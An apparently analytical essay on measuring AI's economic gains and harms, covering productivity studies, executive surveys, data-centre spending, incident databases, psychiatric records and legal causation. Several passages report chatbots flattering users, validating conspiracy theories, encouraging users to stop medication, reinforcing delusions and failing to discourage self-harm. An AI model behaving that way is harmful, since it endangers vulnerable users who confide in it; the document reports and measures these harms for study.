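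Fang and colleagues estimate that the four applications with higher sales were together worth about $5 a year per consumer. This is probably too high for the average shopper, because at least half of it comes from the search experiment, which covered only three languages, chosen because the platform's ordinary translation handled them poorly. They also assume that a typical consumer asks the chatbot a question every two months. The figure is revenue, not profit, and does not subtract the cost of the AI.

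The experiments can't show how much of the extra revenue came from competitors, because the data cover only purchases on this platform. Shoppers' other purchases on the platform did not change significantly, so the extra sales probably did not replace sales elsewhere on the site. Some shoppers may have bought things a month earlier than they otherwise would have. The experiments also don't show what would happen once competitors had similar tools.

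There is some evidence that shoppers were happy with what they bought. Returns did not rise significantly in any of the four experiments with data on them, and they fell by 3.9% with AI descriptions and 11.4% with AI notifications.

### Danish pay records

If AI makes workers more productive, some of the gain might appear in their pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) tested this by linking surveys about chatbot use to Danish administrative records. It used difference-in-differences because chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT launched. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch, for workers or workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

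*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, such as software development and marketing, using records up to December 2024. According to a 2026 summary, it found no meaningful effect on earnings, even among daily users or people who saved more than an hour a day.

Chatbots could still have been useful. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported an average time saving of 3%. If employers passed on a third of that in wages, pay would rise by 1%, and the study cannot rule out an increase that small. The comparison would also miss any change in pay that affected users and non-users equally, such as a fall in the going rate for translation.

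Chatbot users changed occupation slightly more often than similar non-users, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This is weak evidence of a benefit from AI, because people often change jobs for better pay.

### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover more of the economy, but they rely on executives to judge what their firms would have done without AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

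Executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% on average. This figure is rough because the survey offered only broad categories. The researchers counted every "small" effect as 2.5% and every "large" one (more than 5%) as 7.5%, and an executive who thought AI had raised productivity by half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

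Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives forecast their own firms' sales and employment well. Estimating how much of a change is due to AI is a different skill, and the developers in METR's study were bad at it.

A survey of 734 US executives by researchers at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks and Duke University had more positive results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption was "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions, and that productivity gains came mainly from new products and higher demand. The researchers' column *AI, Productivity, and Work* adds that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that the extra revenue had yet to arrive. The executives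 may also have been too optimistic.

Both surveys' definitions of productivity can count business taken from rivals. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, and an earlier version of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* refers to revenue relative to the labour and capital a firm uses. A firm that makes 10 extra sales with the same staff and capital looks more productive on either measure, even if it took 8 of them from competitors. Averaging over many firms would cancel this out if the firms that lost sales reported the losses, but their executives may not know that a rival's AI was the cause.

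### European firms and instrumental variables

Researchers from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank found a much larger effect in a study of more than 12,000 European firms. They estimated that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short run, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. The gains were mostly in medium-sized and large firms.

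Well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI, so the researchers used an instrumental variable: something that changes how likely a firm is to adopt AI but has no other connection with its productivity. One example is the random reminder, described earlier, that encouraged staff to use an assistant. Here the instrument was AI adoption among American firms, matched to the European firms by sector, size, investment and other characteristics. An American firm's decision to adopt AI can't depend on how well run its European counterpart is.

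As with the reminder, the simplest version divides the difference in the outcome by the difference in adoption. Suppose 40% of European firms use AI where their American counterparts have adopted it widely, and 20% do elsewhere. If productivity is 0.8% higher in the first group, the effect of adoption is 0.8% / 0.2 = 4%. (The inputs are invented to match the study's result.)

The method fails if American adoption is connected with European productivity in any other way. An industry with fast-improving technology may attract more AI in America and also grow faster in Europe for reasons unrelated to AI. If that accounted for half of the 0.8% in the example, the true effect would be only 2%. Conversely, American firms that use AI may take customers from their European competitors, which would make adoption look less useful than it is.

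The 4% gain for adopters is hard to reconcile with what executives say. Among the European firms, 24% of small ones and 45% of large ones had adopted AI, so the gain would average between 1.0% and 1.8% across all firms. The German executives in the four-country survey reported an average of no more than 0.29%. The two studies may have covered different years and kinds of AI. Executives may also overlook gains, or the instrument may be capturing the effect of something besides AI.

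### Why large savings could leave small traces

In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other work tasks, and far fewer said they took more leisure. Leisure during working hours would benefit workers without showing up in output or recorded hours. People may be reluctant to admit to idling, but they would have to underreport it badly for leisure to be the main reason that time savings don't appear in output. The other work tasks could also have been of little value, like the dashboards and personal apps that people build only because AI makes them easy to make.

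A simpler explanation is that AI still accounts for a small share of working time. US employees in a related survey used it for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If people get an hour and a half of work done in each of those hours, the gain is 0.9 hours in a 40-hour week, or about 2%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.8% a year, which ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth could easily hide. Large savings on particular tasks are compatible with small effects on the economy. Extrapolations from chat logs give much bigger numbers because they are based on the assumption that everyone uses AI wherever it could help.

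Firms may also need time to reorganize before gains appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a productivity boom followed in the 1990s. About one in five Danish users in supportive workplaces had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, which suggests that some reorganization has begun. But a lack of measurable gains today could mean either that the gains are delayed or that they will never be large. Researchers could test the delay explanation by checking whether firms that adopted AI early and changed how they work outperform similar firms that did not.

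The statistics themselves could be wrong, and even adoption is hard to measure. *Firm Data on AI* found that 78% of American firms were using AI in November 2025, while a Census Bureau survey put the figure at 18% a month later. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* estimated its effects indirectly. In its main model, AI raised productivity, but this result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

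Productivity growth in the United States has risen, but AI is probably not the main reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that productivity grew by only 0.07% on a measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and machines. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second also removes gains from giving workers more equipment, which is one way AI could raise output.

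### Building data centres

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far has come from spending on data centres and their equipment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare what happened with a scenario in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because Americans import most of the equipment, so buying it adds to production abroad. In the model, the central bank also raises interest rates in response, which reduces investment in areas such as housing.

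Adding the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the effect to about 0.6% of GDP, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Together, the two lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model, and that the effects would reverse if the boom ended.

Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This is an accounting share and doesn't measure how much growth the AI boom caused. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Furman thought this might have made up about half of the lost growth. The figure also counted equipment without subtracting imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that subtracting them makes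 AI's contribution to growth in 2025 smaller.

None of these numbers measures a benefit from using AI. If a company spends $1 billion on American labour and materials to build a data centre, GDP includes the $1 billion however useful the data centre turns out to be. The spending is a cost that the company hopes to recover later. When unemployment is low, some of the builders would otherwise have built something else. Higher share prices reflect expected profits, some of which may come at the expense of competitors. Furman's estimates deliberately leave out any productivity gains from AI, which he considers "debatable and not large" so far.

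### What GDP leaves out

GDP also misses benefits that people don't pay for. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a letter from the tax office, GDP may not change. Economists call this kind of benefit consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a consumer and what the consumer pays for it. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large consumer gains from online shopping and fast home internet, so gains from AI could be large too.

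A choice experiment can estimate how much users value AI. Researchers ask users to choose between keeping AI for the next month and giving it up for a payment of randomly varied size. They carry out some of the choices so that people have a reason to answer honestly. METR asked a similar but hypothetical question about how much salary people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools.

Suppose 80% of a free chatbot's users refuse $10 to give it up for a month, 50% refuse $50 and 20% refuse $100. Out of every 100 users, 20 value it at $100 or more, another 30 at $50 or more, and another 30 at $10 or more. Its total value to them is at least

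20 × $100 + 30 × $50 + 30 × $10 = $3,800

or $38 per user per month. (These figures are invented.)

To measure the value of the technology rather than one product, the experiment has to take away every chatbot. Because of spillovers, adding up individual answers can also overstate what AI is worth to a group. A student may demand $100 to give up AI if the rest of the class keeps it, but accept much less if the whole class loses it.

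People's choices also reflect their beliefs, which can be wrong, as METR's first trial showed. Someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot might refuse a large payment to give it up, even if the chatbot was making them lonelier. And if people value AI because it helps them earn more, part of the surplus may already be in GDP, so researchers can't simply add the surplus to GDP.

### Young workers' jobs

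The most widely discussed sign of harm to workers is a fall in employment among people at the start of their careers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. This figure is not adjusted for other changes in the same period, including a sharp rise in interest rates.

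An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarized in *Firm Data on AI*, tried to separate AI from such causes by using payroll records and controlling for shocks to each firm. It estimated a 16% relative fall in employment for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose a firm with falling sales cuts its young staff by 20% in exposed jobs and by 8% in other jobs. Falling sales may explain an 8% cut across the firm, but not the additional 12 points in exposed jobs. But the comparison can't rule out other causes that affect only some occupations. For example, the figures would look much the same if companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped.

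Another test is whether the losses are concentrated in firms that use AI. Entry-level jobs in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI were not driving the trend. This is evidence against AI as the main cause in Denmark up to the end of 2024, before most AI agents arrived. However, a firm could also need fewer juniors because its customers or suppliers use AI.

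Reviews of the evidence differ in emphasis. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. Brookings considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fairly clearly fallen, but it is much less clear how much of the fall AI caused.

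Executives' plans suggest that any effect on jobs would reach young people first. Some of the British executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce their workforce, and they said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Reduced hiring would not show up in layoff figures, and it might not show up in the unemployment rate either, because the data centre boom has been creating jobs while the use of AI may have been removing others.

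## Counting harms from usage data and incident reports

Serious but rare injuries don't show up in economic statistics, and most trials are too small to detect them. So researchers also look for individual cases among people who already use AI, in chat logs, news stories, health records and complaints. Before a harm can be counted, people have to notice it, connect it with AI, record it and decide what kind of event it was. To measure how harmful a system is, researchers then divide the number of cases by the exposure, meaning the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred.

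Cases drop out at every step. Leaving aside mistaken entries,

recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that someone records

Suppose a database lists 10 injuries involving chatbots one year and 60 the next. This could happen because chatbots became six times as dangerous, or because three times as many people used them and journalists reported twice as large a share of the injuries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts from real databases mix up changes in danger, use and reporting, and they propose a way to separate them.

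### Harms nobody notices

In a November 2025 survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026), compared with 13.1% in an earlier survey (McBain, 2025). Of the users in the later survey, 63.3% had told nobody about it. If one of them gets worse, parents and doctors may see the change but have no reason to connect it with a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

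Prevalence surveys like this one reach people who would otherwise go unnoticed, so they are useful for estimating exposure. They are much less useful for counting rare harms. A harm that affects one person in 10,000 would most likely not appear among 1,009 respondents, and people who have died or are very ill don't answer surveys. The survey is also weak evidence of benefit, because the users who called the advice somewhat or very helpful, about 92%, could not know how they would have felt without it.

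Sometimes only the company can notice a failure. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm. Common Sense Media points out in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of such failures.

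#### Complaints from users

Users can reveal a problem that the company missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that social media exposed this fault because it affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that harms only a small group, or that doesn't make for entertaining posts, could go unnoticed for much longer.

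Dai and colleagues propose permanent reporting systems, each for one AI product, in which someone looks for patterns in the reports and acts on them. One model is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, where a pattern such as frequent reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccines leads to further investigation. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

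Incident reports can point to a possible problem even when the number of users is unknown. Suppose delusions come up in 2% of complaints about a company's older models and in 6% of complaints about its new one. The company should investigate, but the new model may be no worse. A news story about chatbots and delusions could have prompted more people to report them just after the model came out.

### Cases in health records

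Health records include people whom journalists never hear about. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They could not search for a diagnosis because "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established one, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*.

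The records contained about 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. Of these, 181 notes on 126 patients mentioned a chatbot. Two researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm, most often delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

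Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this isn't the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes may leave out most users. If only 5% of the patients used one, that would be 2,700 people, and the notes mention 126. Actual use may have been higher, at least by the end of the period. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, although none sampled psychiatric patients. The 54,000 also include many people who never used a chatbot and so could not have been harmed by their own use of one. Both problems make 0.07% too low as a rate among users, but some of the 38 would have become just as ill without a chatbot, which makes it too high.

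Comparing the 38 patients with the 32 who may have benefited doesn't work either, because a psychiatrist is probably more likely to write down that a chatbot encouraged a patient's delusion than that it helped somebody through a lonely evening.

The search also can't show that chatbots caused the harm, as the researchers stress. Suppose chatbots have no effect on delusions, and 200 of 1,000 patients who use them relapse in a given year. Some of the 200 will discuss their delusions with a chatbot, as they might with a relative, and their doctors will note it. A search of the records would then find cases that look like harm from chatbots, even though chatbots caused none. To test for harm, researchers would have to ask every patient about chatbot use at the first appointment and then compare the relapse rates of users and otherwise similar non-users.

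Mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over the period, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks this was partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. He also believes that the 38 cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, given how seldom chatbots appear in the notes, but the records can't show how many more cases there were.

### News stories and incident databases

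The best-known cases come from the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases in which a person's mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. Among the reports that gave enough detail, the outcome was suicide in 57% and admission to a psychiatric hospital in 20%. In the Danish records, delusions were more common than suicidal thoughts and self-harm combined. The difference probably has more to do with which events journalists cover than with how common those events are.

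Chung and colleagues based these percentages on 61 "cases", but there were only 36 actual cases, so they appear to have counted articles instead. If so, a death that five newspapers covered would count five times. The evidence was also thin, since more than half of the 61 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one cited police or medical documents.

Incident databases collect such stories on a larger scale. They depend on the press partly because the reports that EU and Californian law require of companies need not be public. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two main ones:

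- The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in 2026. Volunteers submit articles and human editors sort them. Just 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions, so the count depends a good deal on what a small group of people happens to read.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to one. Language models sort articles from a news service. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may become a second incident.

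Usage data and incident reports are both more likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers than slow or scattered ones. If a credit-scoring program in a poor country wrongly turns down people from certain districts, the applicants may never learn that the program was at fault.

Classification can also change what a case means. The OECD's monitor recorded the Danish search as a single "AI Incident". Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions", although the researchers had said explicitly that they had not established this. Even for a single patient, the right category may be unclear, since a database has to either list a case or leave it out. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were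 corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several factors in a patient's illness but not as the main cause.

#### One question, five counts

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depended almost entirely on how they counted:

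| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| The same entries: cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| The same entries: harms, as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| The same entries: people harmed, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

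Nearly all of the jump in the third row comes from two composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. One assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The other covered OpenAI's announcement of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and publishing that data in effect raised OpenAI's incident count. Those users were in distress, but OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT had answered all of them badly, so the language model probably counted exposure as harm.

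### What OpenAI's figures measure

A company can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over the conversations themselves. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to notice a problem or write it down. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, gave these estimates:

| Possible sign of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
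|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two rows come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated. The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs. (The 0.07% matches the figure from the Danish records only by chance. That one was a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years.)

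To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag conversations. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method could alter them a lot.

When a harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it will flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Researchers can subtract the expected number of false alarms, but if they think the false-alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.10%, they will subtract 900 instead of 1,000. That leaves 190 cases instead of 90, so their estimate will be about twice the true figure. OpenAI did not publish its classifier's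 error rates with the figures.

Estimates of how often people use AI for mental health depend heavily on the definition. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarizes a study that ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The study found that 0.21% involved a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% contained any mental health content. In a sample that people also checked, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary conversations. If it was no more accurate on the full collection, errors alone could produce a figure as large as 4.90%.

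OpenAI's next progress report, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new ways of testing the model, but gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. At the October 2025 rates, 900 million users would include 1.35 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but the rates may have changed. Chakarian reports that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

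#### Distress present and distress caused

The October figures estimate how many users show distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many people would be in distress even if they had never used it. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones. The 0.15% figure would be the same whether ChatGPT had made all of those users' distress worse, eased it or had no effect on it.

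A change in the figure would also be hard to interpret. If ChatGPT became better at responding to people in crisis, more of them might confide in it, and the share of conversations with signs of suicidal intent would rise. If it started refusing to discuss suicide, people might stop mentioning it, and the share would fall.

### Dividing by exposure

Researchers need to know how much people use chatbots to tell whether the chatbots are becoming more dangerous or only more popular. Companies don't publish comparable figures. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* lists 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 750 million "active" users for Gemini, while outside estimates for Claude range from 18 to 30 million.

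An injury rate can rise or fall depending on the unit of exposure. Suppose the number of users rises by half in a year, each user has twice as many conversations, and the number of injuries doubles. Injuries per user have risen by a third (2/1.5), but injuries per conversation have fallen by a third (2/3), because there are three times as many conversations. The rate per user is probably more useful to a parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot, and the rate per conversation to an engineer who wants to know whether its replies have improved.

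Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices explicit. Their method starts with a monitoring question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports for self-driving cars.
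2. A combination of partial sources, such as user numbers and surveys. Incident databases supply a minimum for the harm.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The overall result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. The two trends then place the harm on one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
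|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue what is being done |

Comparing two periods cancels out constant errors. If a database misses 90% of cases in both years, the growth rate is still right. But the growth rate will be wrong if the share of missed cases changes, for example because a lawsuit has made journalists look for more cases.

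#### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event to count was a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No direct measurement exists, so they combined partial sources:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million |
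| Conversations with an inadequate response (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Harm per exposure fell to 0.33/0.60 ≈ 0.56 of its earlier level, while total harm grew by about two-thirds. This makes the trajectory "mitigating", a label that can sound too reassuring when total harm is still growing. (The paper prints the harm-per-exposure ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, with the division inverted.)

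The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- ChatGPT's user numbers grew in a straight line between the published figures, and about 18% of its users were American.
- Its share of web traffic shows how many people used other chatbots.
- In every week of both years, 0.15% of each chatbot's users had one relevant conversation. The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is narrower than seeking support over self-harm.
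- All chatbots responded inadequately 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

The last assumption is the most important. The harm is calculated as the number of relevant conversations times the share with inadequate responses, so dividing by that number gives the share back. The 0.60 for 2024 is an input, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of that year's inputs. The fall in harm per exposure therefore restates OpenAI's test results and isn't based on observing what happened to users.

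According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built those tests around cases that its models did not yet handle well, and their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 2.4 million and 4 million figures are therefore probably much too high.

The direction of the trend is more believable than its size. Clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers, a smaller improvement than the fall from 60% to 8% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. If the share of inadequate responses had fallen by only 52% from its August level, to about 29%, there would have been roughly 5 million such responses in 2025, and harm per exposure would have been about 0.42, still well below 0.60. OpenAI also estimated a 65% reduction in inadequate responses in real traffic after its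 later updates, though outsiders can't check this figure.

Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 136,000 inadequate responses in January 2024 and 129,000 in December 2025, although seven times as many Americans were using chatbots by then. The total for 2025 is higher because of the months before August, when use was growing and the assumed share was still 60%. By the end of the year, total harm would have been falling too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

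To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within roughly those limits and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. These percentages depend on the two factors, which were rough judgments, and don't account for the possibility that an average over all chatbots is misleading. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, and companion apps popular with teenagers may not have improved as ChatGPT did. Harm per exposure could have risen on those apps while the average fell.

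More recent tests suggest that models have continued to improve. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and recent models almost never endorsed suicide. These rates can't simply replace the 60% and 8% in the calculation, because the users were simulated and many were deliberately difficult cases. Counting inadequate responses also doesn't measure harm directly, since some people ignore a bad reply and others come to harm after a good one.

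#### Harms that people cause on purpose

The method has more trouble with deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by counting everyone fraudsters might target as exposed, rather than only the people they did target. With that denominator, harm per exposure would double if fraudsters made twice as many calls, even if the cloned voices were no more convincing.

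## Deciding whether an AI system caused one person's injury

Even a perfectly measured rate of harm doesn't show which users the AI harmed. A court has to decide that one person at a time, and it usually starts with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct caused the injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. In a US civil case, the claimant has to show that the conduct more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%.

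The complaint is usually about something narrower than offering a chatbot at all. If a family complains that a chatbot kept talking about suicide when it should have ended the conversation, the relevant comparison is the same chatbot with that safeguard. If the person would have died even with the safeguard, its absence did not cause the death, even if the person would have lived had chatbots not existed.

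### Two treatments with the same death rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. They score each outcome by how good it is for the person, and they choose a default action to compare with, such as a placebo for a drug or standard practice for a negligent doctor. Then

harm = average of max(0, value under the default − value actually obtained)

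The average covers everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Taking the maximum with zero stops a benefit in one possible case from cancelling a harm in another.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If the patients whom treatment 2 kills were as likely as anyone else to survive untreated, the results for 100 patients are:

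| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save a net 30 people, so a trial would find 20% mortality with either. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 causes half the deaths among the people who take it. A family that blamed the treatment for a death would therefore be wrong every time with treatment 1 and half the time with treatment 2. A court couldn't tell from the death rates which kind of treatment a patient had received. Richens and colleagues can tell the two apart only because they specify how each treatment works.

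### How many people an average can hide

Let p1 be the risk of a bad outcome with the AI and p0 the risk without it. The share of people harmed is the share who have the bad outcome with the AI and would not have had it otherwise. If the two risks are all that researchers know, this share is

at least max(0, p1 − p0) and at most min(p1, 1 − p0)

The share is at its minimum when everyone who would have been harmed without the AI is also harmed with it, so the AI causes only the excess cases. The share can't exceed p1, because it includes only people who have the bad outcome with the AI, or 1 − p0, because the remaining p0 would have had that outcome anyway.

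If 2% of people have a bad outcome with a chatbot and 2% would have one without it, the average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Among 100 million users, the chatbot might have harmed nobody, or it might have harmed 2 million people and protected another 2 million.

Results for separate groups can narrow the range. Suppose the chatbot raises the risk from 1% to 3% for half its users and lowers it from 3% to 1% for the other half. The overall risk is still 2% with or without the chatbot. But the chatbot must have harmed at least 2% of the first half, which is 1% of all users, so the range shrinks to between 1% and 2%.

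### The probability of causation

Lawyers and epidemiologists often use a ratio of risks to estimate how likely it is that an exposure caused a given person's illness. If RR is the risk with the AI divided by the risk without it, the excess fraction is

(p1 − p0) / p1 = (RR − 1) / RR

This is the excess number of cases as a share of all cases among users. It equals the probability of causation, the chance that a user who was injured would otherwise have escaped, only under four conditions:

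- The ratio reflects the AI's effect and not selection. If people already at risk use chatbots more, RR will be too high.
- The AI never prevents the injury in anyone. If it does, the excess fraction is only a minimum.
- The AI doesn't just bring injuries forward. If someone who would have died in December dies in March because of a chatbot, the annual count of deaths is unchanged, even though the chatbot cost that person nine months of life.
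- Nothing is known about the claimant that sets them apart from the other injured users.

Suppose a harm affects 3 in 10,000 users, and would affect 2 in 10,000 without the AI. RR is 1.5, so the excess fraction is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Among a million users, 300 are harmed, 100 of them because of the AI. If the four conditions hold, each of the 300 claimants has a one-in-three chance of being among those 100. That is below 50%, so all 300 lose, and the company pays nothing for the 100 injuries it caused.

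A claimant with only group evidence needs a relative risk (RR) above 2 to win. Above that threshold, the company also pays for injuries the AI did not cause. If the risk were 5 in 10,000, the probability that the AI caused any one claimant's injury would be 60%, so all 500 would win, including 200 who would have been injured anyway. Paying every claimant a share of their losses equal to that probability would charge the company the right total whether the RR is above or below 2, but it would underpay everyone the AI injured and pay people it did not injure.

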